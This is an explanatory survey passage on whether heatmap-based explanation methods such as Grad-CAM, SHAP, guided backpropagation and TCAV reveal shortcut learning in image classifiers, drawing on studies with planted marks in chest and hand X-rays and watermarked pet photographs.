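A classifier that depends on the background can still produce a well-placed heatmap. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, using photographs of cats and dogs in which the species was linked to the background during training. They trained two networks using boxes around the animals. One learned to give more weight to positions inside the box before classifying the image, and the other learned to produce heatmaps that matched the box. They then tested both on animals with the background removed and on photographs with the backgrounds swapped.

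Without the background, both networks were right 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Swapping the background changed about 74% of their predictions. Yet for the network trained to match its heatmap to the box, 61.5% of the heatmap lay inside the box. The figure for the other network was 34.8%, which is not well concentrated, so the counterexample depends mainly on the first network. A network may also do badly on blank backgrounds because it was never trained on them, but that objection does not apply to the swapped backgrounds.

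This can happen because each position in a network's last layers combines information from a large part of the picture. Information about the background can therefore reach positions over the animal, and Grad-CAM can highlight those positions. A heatmap from these layers indicates where the evidence is in the network, which may not be where it was in the photograph.

### Training classifiers to have sensible heatmaps

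If heatmaps can reveal a shortcut, it is natural to ask whether correcting the heatmaps during training would remove it. Ross and colleagues proposed a way to do this by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_n \sum_i \left(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

$A_{ni}$ is 1 if someone has marked pixel $i$ of image $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient is that of the summed log probabilities of all classes. If the gradient is 0.2 at an irrelevant pixel, that pixel adds 0.04 to the sum, while a relevant pixel adds nothing. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with the penalty overcame the problem with the grey patches.

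Their paper also describes a method that doesn't need marked regions. After training one network, they trained another with a penalty for relying on the pixels that had mattered most to the first, and repeated the process. On small artificial images that two rules could classify equally well, the first network learned one rule and the second learned the other. An expert could then choose between the networks, which would help with an unsuspected shortcut as long as the expert recognised it in the heatmaps.

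In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether better heatmaps and better predictions go together. Their artificial images contained one or two crosses and a corner box whose position indicated the answer, and they reversed that position in the test images. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got nearly every test image wrong. Several methods that used outlines of the crosses moved the heatmaps away from the box and improved the predictions, so the overlap score was a good guide to performance in this experiment.

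The exception was a network trained on images with scrambled surroundings. It performed well on the reversed images, but its heatmaps still highlighted the box, so an analyst relying on them would have rejected a sound network.

On real chest X-rays, the link largely disappeared. Viviano and colleagues created two tasks in which a disease was associated with the hospital or with the angle of the X-ray, and changed this association in the test images. Training with outlines drawn by experts improved accuracy, but the networks whose heatmaps best matched the outlines did not consistently perform best. The researchers conclude that the cause of poor performance on new data may not always be in a particular part of the image.

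Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, separated the effects more carefully. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background linked to the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then compared four additions to ordinary training, each of which used the outline of the clothing:

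- **Object only:** classify the clothing correctly with everything else removed.
- **Object removed:** give every class a similar probability when the clothing is missing.
- **Penalised heatmap:** keep the input gradients low outside the clothing.
- **Matched heatmap:** make the input gradients resemble the outline.

The two heatmap methods raised the share of the heatmap on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. When the shortcuts were random, however, they improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the object alone improved it by up to 4.8 points, although its heatmaps improved less. (These gains are somewhat flattering, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each addition by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts.)

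They also tested the networks on pictures that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone most reliably shifted the networks towards using the clothing, especially when the shortcut was the square or a strongly linked background. It worked less well for the tint, which stays on the clothing when the background is removed.

The training seems to have changed the heatmaps' appearance more than the network's behaviour. The improvement was clear in input gradients and closely related maps, but weaker and less consistent in LIME and other methods that hide parts of the image. If the networks had fully switched to the clothing, the change should have appeared in all of these methods. In one case with the coloured square, combining all four additions improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and heatmap placement, but made the heatmaps worse at predicting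 which pixels would change the answer.

Liang and colleagues found a similar result with ordinary bird photographs. Of 5,794 test predictions by a normally trained network, 1.24% had at least 90% confidence but less than half of the heatmap inside the box around the bird. For a network trained with the boxes, the figure was 0.06%, or three or four photographs instead of about 72. Accuracy stayed at about 75%. When the researchers damaged only the background with noise and blur, the box-trained network scored 72.0% and the normally trained one 71.1%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The box-trained network was more sensitive to damage to the bird, so its behaviour had changed slightly. But anyone who used misplaced heatmaps as a warning would have lost nearly all the warnings despite how little the behaviour had changed.

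Such training can work, as when Chefer and colleagues' retraining with outlined objects raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 5 points. But a better heatmap alone does not establish that the training worked.

### Should a heatmap look reasonable?

Jin and colleagues object in principle to judging explanation methods by their overlap with human marks, because nobody asks for an explanation merely to learn where the object is. A method that outlined the labelled object in every image would get a perfect score, even when the classifier was wrong or relied on the background. It would detect objects well but explain nothing about the classifier. Such maps would encourage over-reliance, and people might stop trusting the system altogether once they noticed sensible maps beside wrong answers.

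Boggust and colleagues accept that heatmaps can be unfaithful, but treat this as a separate problem. Their scores work with any heatmap method, so the scoring should improve as the methods do. This is reasonable, but developers who choose a method for its high overlap scores would favour the maps that Jin and colleagues warn about.

Jin and colleagues do see a use for overlap scores as a low-effort substitute for human judgement. The scores should then be judged by whether low scores coincide with wrong answers or a learned bias, not by whether the scores are high. The digit experiment meets this standard, because the score was far lower for the colour model, but the chest X-ray comparison does not. Training a classifier to match the human marks also weakens the score as a test, because the score can then rise without a corresponding change in what the classifier uses.

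## Planted marks in chest X-rays: explanation methods compared

Experimenters can also use planted shortcuts, such as the coloured squares on the digits, to compare explanation methods. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) compared six methods this way on chest X-rays, and two did well. However, a study from February 2026 found that several popular heatmap methods highlight an eye-catching mark almost as strongly when the classifier has no reason to rely on it as when it does.

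### A rising score and a worsening classifier

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They planted three kinds of mark that imitate faults in real X-rays: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. Each training set had one kind of mark, on 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the images with an enlarged heart and on none of the others. The test images had the same mark in the same proportion, as they would if engineers had split one flawed collection at random.

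The standard performance score for such a classifier is the AUC. This is the AUROC for separating X-rays with the disease from those without it, rather than right answers from wrong ones. For all three marks, the AUC rose with the share of marked images and came close to 1 when every diseased image had a mark.

Suppose a classifier that uses only the heart has an AUC of 0.85. A second classifier differs only in that it scores every marked image above every unmarked one. If a share $p$ of the diseased images and none of the healthy ones have a mark, the second classifier's AUC is $p + (1-p) \times 0.85$.

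| Share of diseased images with a mark | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on test images with the same marks | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.925 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AUC on test images without marks | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A real network could do worse than the bottom row, because it needs to learn less about hearts when the mark makes the task easier.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

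Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP gives each feature an importance value for a single prediction, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) compares the features to the players and the prediction to the payout.

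Suppose an X-ray has only two patches, the heart and a tag, and a classifier gives these probabilities of an enlarged heart when some patches are hidden:

| Visible patches | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Heart only | 0.30 |
| Tag only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The tag's contribution depends on when it appears. If it appears first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.80, adding 0.70. If it appears after the heart, it adds 0.60. SHAP takes the average, 0.65. The heart adds 0.20 if it appears first and 0.10 if it appears after the tag, so its share is 0.15. The two shares add up to 0.80, the difference between the probability with both patches and the probability with neither. LIME does not guarantee this. In the husky example, its linear model gave the complete photograph 0.88 instead of 0.90.

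With $n$ patches, SHAP averages over every order in which they could appear:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all patches, $S$ is a set that leaves out patch $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the patches in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the patches in $S$ come before patch $i$. As with LIME, a real image has too many combinations to test, so practical versions use approximations. The version in the X-ray study first divides the credit among large blocks of the image, then among smaller blocks inside them.

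### Guided backpropagation, latent shift and Attri-Net

Sun and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM, LIME and three other methods. Guided backpropagation is a modified input gradient. Most units in a convolutional network output zero unless their input is positive. When software computes an ordinary gradient, working backwards from the output, it blocks the signal at units that had output zero. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative:

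$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

$R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving at a unit from the layer above, $f^l$ is the unit's own output, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. If two active units receive signals of 0.5 and −0.4, ordinary backpropagation passes both back, but guided backpropagation passes back only the 0.5. The resulting maps look cleaner, but they no longer measure how the output responds to each pixel.

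*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) describes a way to make counterfactual X-rays. Like Pohland and Tomlin's most reliable method, it adjusts an autoencoder's compressed code and rebuilds the image. It shifts the code in the direction that changes the classifier's output, and the explanation is the set of places where the rebuilt image differs.

These methods all explain a finished classifier, in this study a ResNet50. Attri-Net, from Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, is a classifier with an explanation built in. According to Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, it works in two stages. A generator network first draws a map of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of a given disease. During training, another network tries to distinguish the altered X-rays from real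 disease-free ones, which forces the changes to be realistic. Attri-Net then shrinks the map to a 10-by-10 grid and computes the probability of the disease from the grid alone:

$$p = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,m_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the value in one cell of the grid, $w_{ij}$ is the learned weight for that cell, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The explanation is the set of products $w_{ij}m_{ij}$, the same values the classifier adds up. On CheXpert, Attri-Net performed almost as well as ResNet50, with an AUC of 0.873 over five findings compared with 0.875.

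The explanation is exact only for the second stage, because the generator is itself a deep network and nothing explains why it draws a particular change. The generator could in principle respond to a tag in the corner by drawing a change over the heart. With Liang and colleagues' cat and dog classifiers, heatmaps could similarly fall on the animal while the predictions depended on the background.

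### Two ways to score an explanation

Sun and colleagues' first measure is confounder sensitivity:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{pixels of the mark among the 10\% most highlighted}}{\text{all pixels of the mark}}$$

In an image of 100,000 pixels with a tag covering 500, the score is 0.8 if 400 of the tag's pixels are among the 10,000 most highlighted. The location of the other 9,600 highlighted pixels doesn't affect the score. A random heatmap would score 0.1 on average. A mark that covered a fifth of the image could score at most 0.5, so scores for marks of different sizes are not strictly comparable.

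*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that a faithful explanation should also leave out regions that do not influence the output. Confounder sensitivity is designed not to penalise highlighting outside the planted mark, because the classifier may also be using the heart.

The other measure is the normalised cross-correlation between the explanation of an image with the mark, $a$, and the explanation of the same image without it, $b$. In its usual form, this is

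$$\text{NCC} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages of the two maps. The result is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated. If adding the mark changed the prediction, the explanation should have changed as well, so a low value is good.

For both measures, Sun and colleagues used at most 100 images per test, and only images whose prediction flipped when they added or removed the mark. This filter ensures that the mark affected the prediction, but it weakens the test for false alarms. They expected a good method to score zero for confounder sensitivity when the classifier had been trained without marks. But if a mark flips such a classifier's prediction, a heatmap that highlights the mark is correct. To measure false alarms, they would have needed images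 on which the mark made no difference.

### Which methods found the marks

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal of high confounder sensitivity and low correlation. SHAP was extremely good at detecting the tag but weak on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues suggest that a small tag is likely to fit entirely inside one of SHAP's patches. A thin line is probably harder to detect because it crosses many patches and fills only a small part of each. LIME had a related weakness on Telnoff and colleagues' scanned documents.

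Attri-Net had the most balanced results, and only its maps made the bright lines recognisable to a person. The gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, did poorly. Guided backpropagation's confounder sensitivity was about the same whether or not the classifier had learned to use the mark, so a developer could not use it to tell a sound classifier from a faulty one, even if it often highlighted a real shortcut.

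The comparison between SHAP and Attri-Net is not quite fair, because SHAP explained a ResNet50 classifier while Attri-Net explained its own predictions. On marked images, SHAP tended to highlight only the mark, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of the disease. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers may have used different evidence, in which case both explanations could be right.

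Some results are missing for the 100% training sets, where the shortcut was strongest, because no prediction flipped when the mark was added or removed. This is odd, since a classifier that relied entirely on the mark should change its answer whenever the mark is removed.

Sun and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on Attri-Net, adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the training images with an enlarged heart. They then examined the average map that Attri-Net learns for each disease. In the map for enlarged heart, 74.7% of the tag's pixels were among the 10% most highlighted, and the text was legible. The tag was also faintly visible in the map for oedema (fluid in the lungs), although the researchers had not linked it to that diagnosis. The two conditions often occur together, so the shortcut had apparently spread from one to the other.

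They then retrained Attri-Net with a penalty for using anything outside the centre of the image, and the figure fell from 74.7% to 0.2%. They did not report whether the retrained classifier did better on images without the tag. Dembinsky and colleagues had found that this kind of training can improve heatmaps more than it improves the classifier's behaviour, so the lower figure does not by itself show that the classifier had stopped using the shortcut.

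Sun and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty classifiers goes further than their evidence, which covers one disease and three marks whose positions they knew. Both measures and the filter require knowing where the mark is, and anyone who knows that can simply remove the mark and see whether the prediction flips. It is harder to find a problem when nobody knows what to look for, and testing whether the methods help with that would need a different experiment.

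### A watermark that carries no information

Every method in the X-ray study faced marks that stand out. A heatmap that simply highlighted whatever stood out would also have found them. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this explanation with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They put a pale, translucent watermark near the top of some pictures and trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the collection:

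- **Shortcut:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- **Balanced:** half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it gave no information about the animal.
- **Clean:** no picture had it.

They trained 25 networks for each version and tested all of them on new pictures from all three. The average AUCs confirm that only the first group had learned a harmful shortcut:

| Training pictures | Shortcut test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Clean test pictures |
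|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Clean | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps with five methods. The first, deconvolution, is a predecessor of guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP's shares from gradients instead of by hiding patches. The last two were versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For comparison, they ran an edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness without using any classifier.

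Their measure was the average importance of a pixel in the watermark divided by the average importance of a pixel in the whole picture. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average. These were the results for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Shortcut networks | Balanced networks | Clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
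| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

On the same pictures without the watermark, the five methods' scores for that area ranged from 0.99 to 1.24. The heatmaps therefore responded strongly to the watermark's presence but hardly at all to its role in training. Its presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, depending on the method, while whether a network came from the shortcut group or the balanced group explained only 2% to 3%.

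The second figure makes the method look slightly worse than it is, because it includes pictures without the watermark, on which the two groups should look similar. On watermarked cats alone, the reported averages and standard errors imply that a shortcut network's Gradient SHAP score would exceed a balanced network's about two times in three. This is better than chance but not good enough to judge a classifier by. A developer with only one network would also have no balanced one to compare it with, and would see the watermark highlighted whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

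The high scores for the clean networks may partly reflect a real effect of the watermark, which was new to those networks and lowered their AUC from 0.898 on clean pictures to 0.871 on balanced ones. The balanced networks provide better evidence of false alarms, because the watermark barely affected their AUC. But even they may have used the watermark's pixels to infer what was underneath, and Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network could make it worse.

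### The same picture with its colours encoded backwards

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them equally well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned less importance to the watermarked area when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the shortcut and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still assigned more importance to the watermark.

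The reversal makes sense because integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε all roughly multiply a pixel's gradient by its value. Suppose a watermark pixel has a value of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.2, so its importance is 0.18. After inversion, its value is 0.1 and its gradient is −0.2, which gives −0.02. Clark and colleagues discarded the sign, so its importance is 0.02. The pixel's effect on the prediction is the same, but its importance is a ninth as large.

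Another experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. The task was to distinguish 15,000 photographs of animals from 15,000 of vehicles. In the shortcut version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. Networks trained on this version had an AUC of 0.968 on pictures with the same shortcut, but only 0.643 when lightness was unrelated to the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in lighter pictures and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both lighter and darker pictures, but only for the shortcut networks, as a faithful method should.

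### How much of the X-ray result survives?

The watermark experiment gives good reason to distrust the common inference that a classifier relied on a suspicious mark because a heatmap highlights it. It also fits Sun and colleagues' finding about guided backpropagation. Their other results would be stronger if they had included an edge detector and a classifier trained with tags on equal shares of healthy and diseased patients. A low correlation between maps with and without the mark is not enough evidence of reliance on the mark, since an edge detector's map also changes when a mark is added.

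But Clark and colleagues did not test the two methods that did best on the X-rays, SHAP with patches and Attri-Net. Gradient SHAP has much the same name and theory as the SHAP used on the X-rays, but it calculates importance differently. SHAP with patches hides parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. If hiding a patch never changes the output, the patch is given exactly zero importance, however bright it is. The method can still mislead when the network reacts to whatever covers a patch, as in Jain and colleagues' flatworm example, but multiplying by brightness does not cause that error. Attri-Net uses a generator, which works differently from both kinds of SHAP, and nobody has run the watermark test on it.

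The criticism may not apply equally to every use of gradient-based heatmaps either. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports an experiment on images of horses and zebras, with a watermark on a growing share of the zebras. The researchers made heatmaps with a version of LRP and averaged the watermark's importance rank among 12 kinds of image segment. When a quarter of the training images had the watermark, its average rank was already about 2.3, although accuracy with and without the watermark differed by only 3.6 percentage points. As the share grew further, the rank improved only to 1.5, while the accuracy gap grew to 50 points.

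Every network was tested on images with the watermark, so the watermark's prominence cannot explain the change in rank. Averaging over many images and comparing several networks evidently revealed a difference that would be hard to see in one heatmap. The rank also served as an early warning, since it changed before accuracy did.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they used one network design and default settings, and that what a network had learned did have some influence. Discarding the sign may also have hidden useful information, because a watermark that counts as evidence for "dog" differs from one that pushes the output in no consistent direction. The X-ray study is still reasonable evidence that patch-based SHAP can find a small tag on which a classifier relies. It is much weaker evidence of how often SHAP would highlight a tag that the classifier ignores.

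### Randomising the network

Researchers suspected much earlier that heatmaps might show the picture more than the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and made a new heatmap at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys the network's training, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned.

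On an Inception network trained on ImageNet, ordinary gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation failed because its map still showed a recognisable bird after every layer had random weights. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, since the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once but the outline of the bird remained visible. Anyone who looked only at the size of the values could have mistaken the new map for the old one.

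In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but could not generalise from. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector and showed that even a single layer with random weights can produce gradients that trace edges. This happens because the gradient follows the local pattern of active units, which changes at an edge and stays constant in a uniform area.

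These checks became widely used, but later work found that a method could fail them for other reasons. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of it. They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ between the two networks. In one, each picture contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. The method can therefore depend on what a network has learned, though the evidence is example pictures, not a measured success rate.

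A method can also pass a randomization check just by being noisy. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that random noise gets close to the best possible score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. This gives noisy methods such as plain gradients an advantage. When they instead covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients.

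Binder and colleagues also explain why a good heatmap should change only partly when a network's upper layers are randomised. When they did this, the heatmap for a golf scene still highlighted the ball and the flagstick but not the lake. The untouched lower layers did not respond to the smooth water, so the layers above could not use it, whatever their weights. They accept that an explanation should depend on the network, but argue against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change.

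Researchers now mostly treat the checks as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one as a supplementary test while noting Binder and colleagues' objections. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one on their method for finding sufficient regions. On 100 ImageNet images, the regions for the trained and randomised networks had an average IoU of only 0.042. This shows that the method does more than detect edges, but not that its regions would expose a shortcut.

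A trained network without the shortcut is a harder comparison than a random one, because the two trained networks share most of what they have learned. *ICON decomposition* (2026) applies this test to methods based on human-defined concepts. The researchers added an artificial microscope lens to skin-cancer images at ten different rates and trained a network at each rate. Their method clearly distinguished the network trained at the 40% rate from the clean one, while three other concept methods showed only slight and inconsistent differences.

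## Hospital tags in hand X-rays: when nobody knows what to look for

Sun and colleagues knew where they had put the marks on their chest X-rays, so they could score an explanation by whether it highlighted that spot. A developer who receives a finished classifier doesn't know of any such spot to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods in both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They concluded that the methods can confirm a visible shortcut that somebody already suspects, but are ineffective when nobody suspects one. The evidence about unsuspected shortcuts is more mixed than their conclusion suggests.

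### Building a classifier that relies on a tag

The main task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. The researchers planted a shortcut in the training images of a single stage, such as pre-puberty. The shortcut was either a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background, which people are much less likely to notice than the other two. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays graded for arthritis and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

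Planting a shortcut does not guarantee that a network will use it, so they measured each classifier's reliance with a spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x_{\text{tag}}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is the class that had the tag in training, $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for an image without the tag, and $x_{\text{tag}}$ is the same image with the tag added. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 clean X-rays some label other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag changes 900 of those labels to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a classifier spurious, or faulty, if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

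As with the marks on the chest X-rays, anyone who already suspects the tag can run this test without an explanation method.

### Heatmaps, concepts and influential training images

Four of the methods produce heatmaps. Two of them, input gradients and guided backpropagation, appeared in the earlier experiments with planted marks. SmoothGrad makes input gradients less noisy by averaging them over many copies of the image, each with different random noise $\varepsilon_n$ added:

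$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_x f_c(x + \varepsilon_n)$$

Adebayo and colleagues used 50 copies. If a pixel's gradient is 0.9, −0.7 and 0.1 in three copies, the average is 0.1. A pixel with steadier gradients of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 averages 0.5 and stands out.

Integrated gradients addresses a different weakness of the input gradient, which can be zero at a pixel that matters. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel brightens from black to half brightness, then stays at 1. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although blacking out the pixel would remove the whole output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a starting image $\bar{x}$, here entirely black, to the real image:

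$$M_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\bigl(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1 and the pixel gets its full importance of 1. A black pixel always gets zero because it does not differ from the starting image.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper in which people misread heatmaps about half the time. The user collects images that show a concept, such as a tag, and others that do not. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the network's internal features, and its weights give a direction $v$ that stands for the concept. The method then checks whether moving an image's features $h$ in that direction would raise the score of class $c$:

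$$\text{sensitivity} = \nabla_h f_c(h) \cdot v$$

With a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. For the hand X-rays, the researchers used the planted shortcuts and six anatomical concepts: three sets of finger joints, the two forearm bones, and the wrist.

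Influence functions rank the training images. They estimate how the loss on a test image $t$ would change if training image $i$ counted slightly more during training:

$$I(t, i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell_t^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

The two gradients measure how each image's loss responds to the network's weights $\theta$, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around its minimum. For a network with one weight, gradients of 0.5 and 0.4 and a curvature of 2, the influence is −0.5 × 0.4 / 2, or −0.1, so extra emphasis on the training image would lower the test image's loss. A real network has too many weights for this calculation, so Adebayo and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate each network and computed the influences on the linear model instead. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs, so the rankings describe the networks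 only approximately.

### A tag that somebody suspects

To score the heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM (the structural similarity index), which compares the local patterns in two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ideal map for a faulty classifier highlights the tag and nothing else. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

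| Heatmaps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier and ideal map, tagged images | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal classifier and ideal map, tagged images | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal classifiers, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and normal classifiers, clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

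The top row measures how well the methods detect a known shortcut. All four highlighted the tag reasonably well when the classifier relied on it. The next row measures false alarms, and its values of 0.46 to 0.61 suggest that the methods also highlighted the tag when the classifier ignored it. On the dog photographs, the input gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal classifiers (0.76) than for the faulty ones (0.71).

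The false-alarm figures need a baseline that the paper does not give. Two maps can resemble each other because both are blank over most of the picture, so a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that a map highlights the tag. A comparison with the same classifier's maps for clean images would have shown whether it does. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment is better evidence of false alarms, because it included networks for which the mark carried no information.

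The heatmaps failed on the blurred backgrounds. Their similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hands and at most 0.35 on the other images. Even if a map highlighted the background, a reader could not tell from it that blur was the problem. But another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the hands, so the size of the failure is uncertain.

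Some shortcuts may be even harder to see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images, although human experts could see no sign of it.

When the researchers tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It also did better than the heatmaps on false alarms, giving no significant sign that normal classifiers relied on the tag. Influence functions responded to all three shortcuts. When a test image contained a shortcut, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for faulty classifiers than for normal ones. A person would still have to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common.

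A standard check on training-image rankings could make a faulty classifier look better. The check counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, on the theory that sensible influences should share that class. If every tagged training image shows a pre-pubertal hand, a classifier that matches images by tag will also match them by class. Scores on this check improved for the faulty classifiers, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence.

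### Does a different heatmap amount to a warning?

To imitate a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal classifiers on clean images. They call the result the cause-for-concern measure. If the two classifiers' heatmaps look alike, the developer cannot detect the fault from them. Guided backpropagation produced similar heatmaps for both classifiers, with a similarity of 0.75 on the hand X-rays. This fits the earlier finding that guided backpropagation heatmaps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights.

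For the other three methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale. The faulty classifiers' maps therefore differed from the normal ones, but the paper concludes that they showed no sign of the shortcut.

The numbers alone neither support nor refute that conclusion, because two normal classifiers' maps might differ just as much. The researchers trained five classifiers of each kind from different random starting points, so they could have compared the normal ones with one another, but they don't report that comparison. A similarity of 0.37 between two normal classifiers' maps would mean the low values were ordinary variation, while 0.80 would mean the shortcut had left a clear trace even in images without a tag. Poudel and Veksler's lung-scan study had the same gap, since they never ran LIME twice on one network.

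A developer might miss even a clear trace in the heatmap, because they have one classifier and no normal copy to compare it with. The heatmap would have to look wrong by itself. Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion may well be right for that reason, but it requires evidence about what people notice, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

The measure also assumes that a developer who does not know about a shortcut has no images that contain it. This is realistic when the developer tests the classifier on X-rays from another hospital, but test images from the same collection would contain the tag too. Someone who looked through the heatmaps for those images might repeatedly see the tag highlighted, as the students did with the snow behind the wolves.

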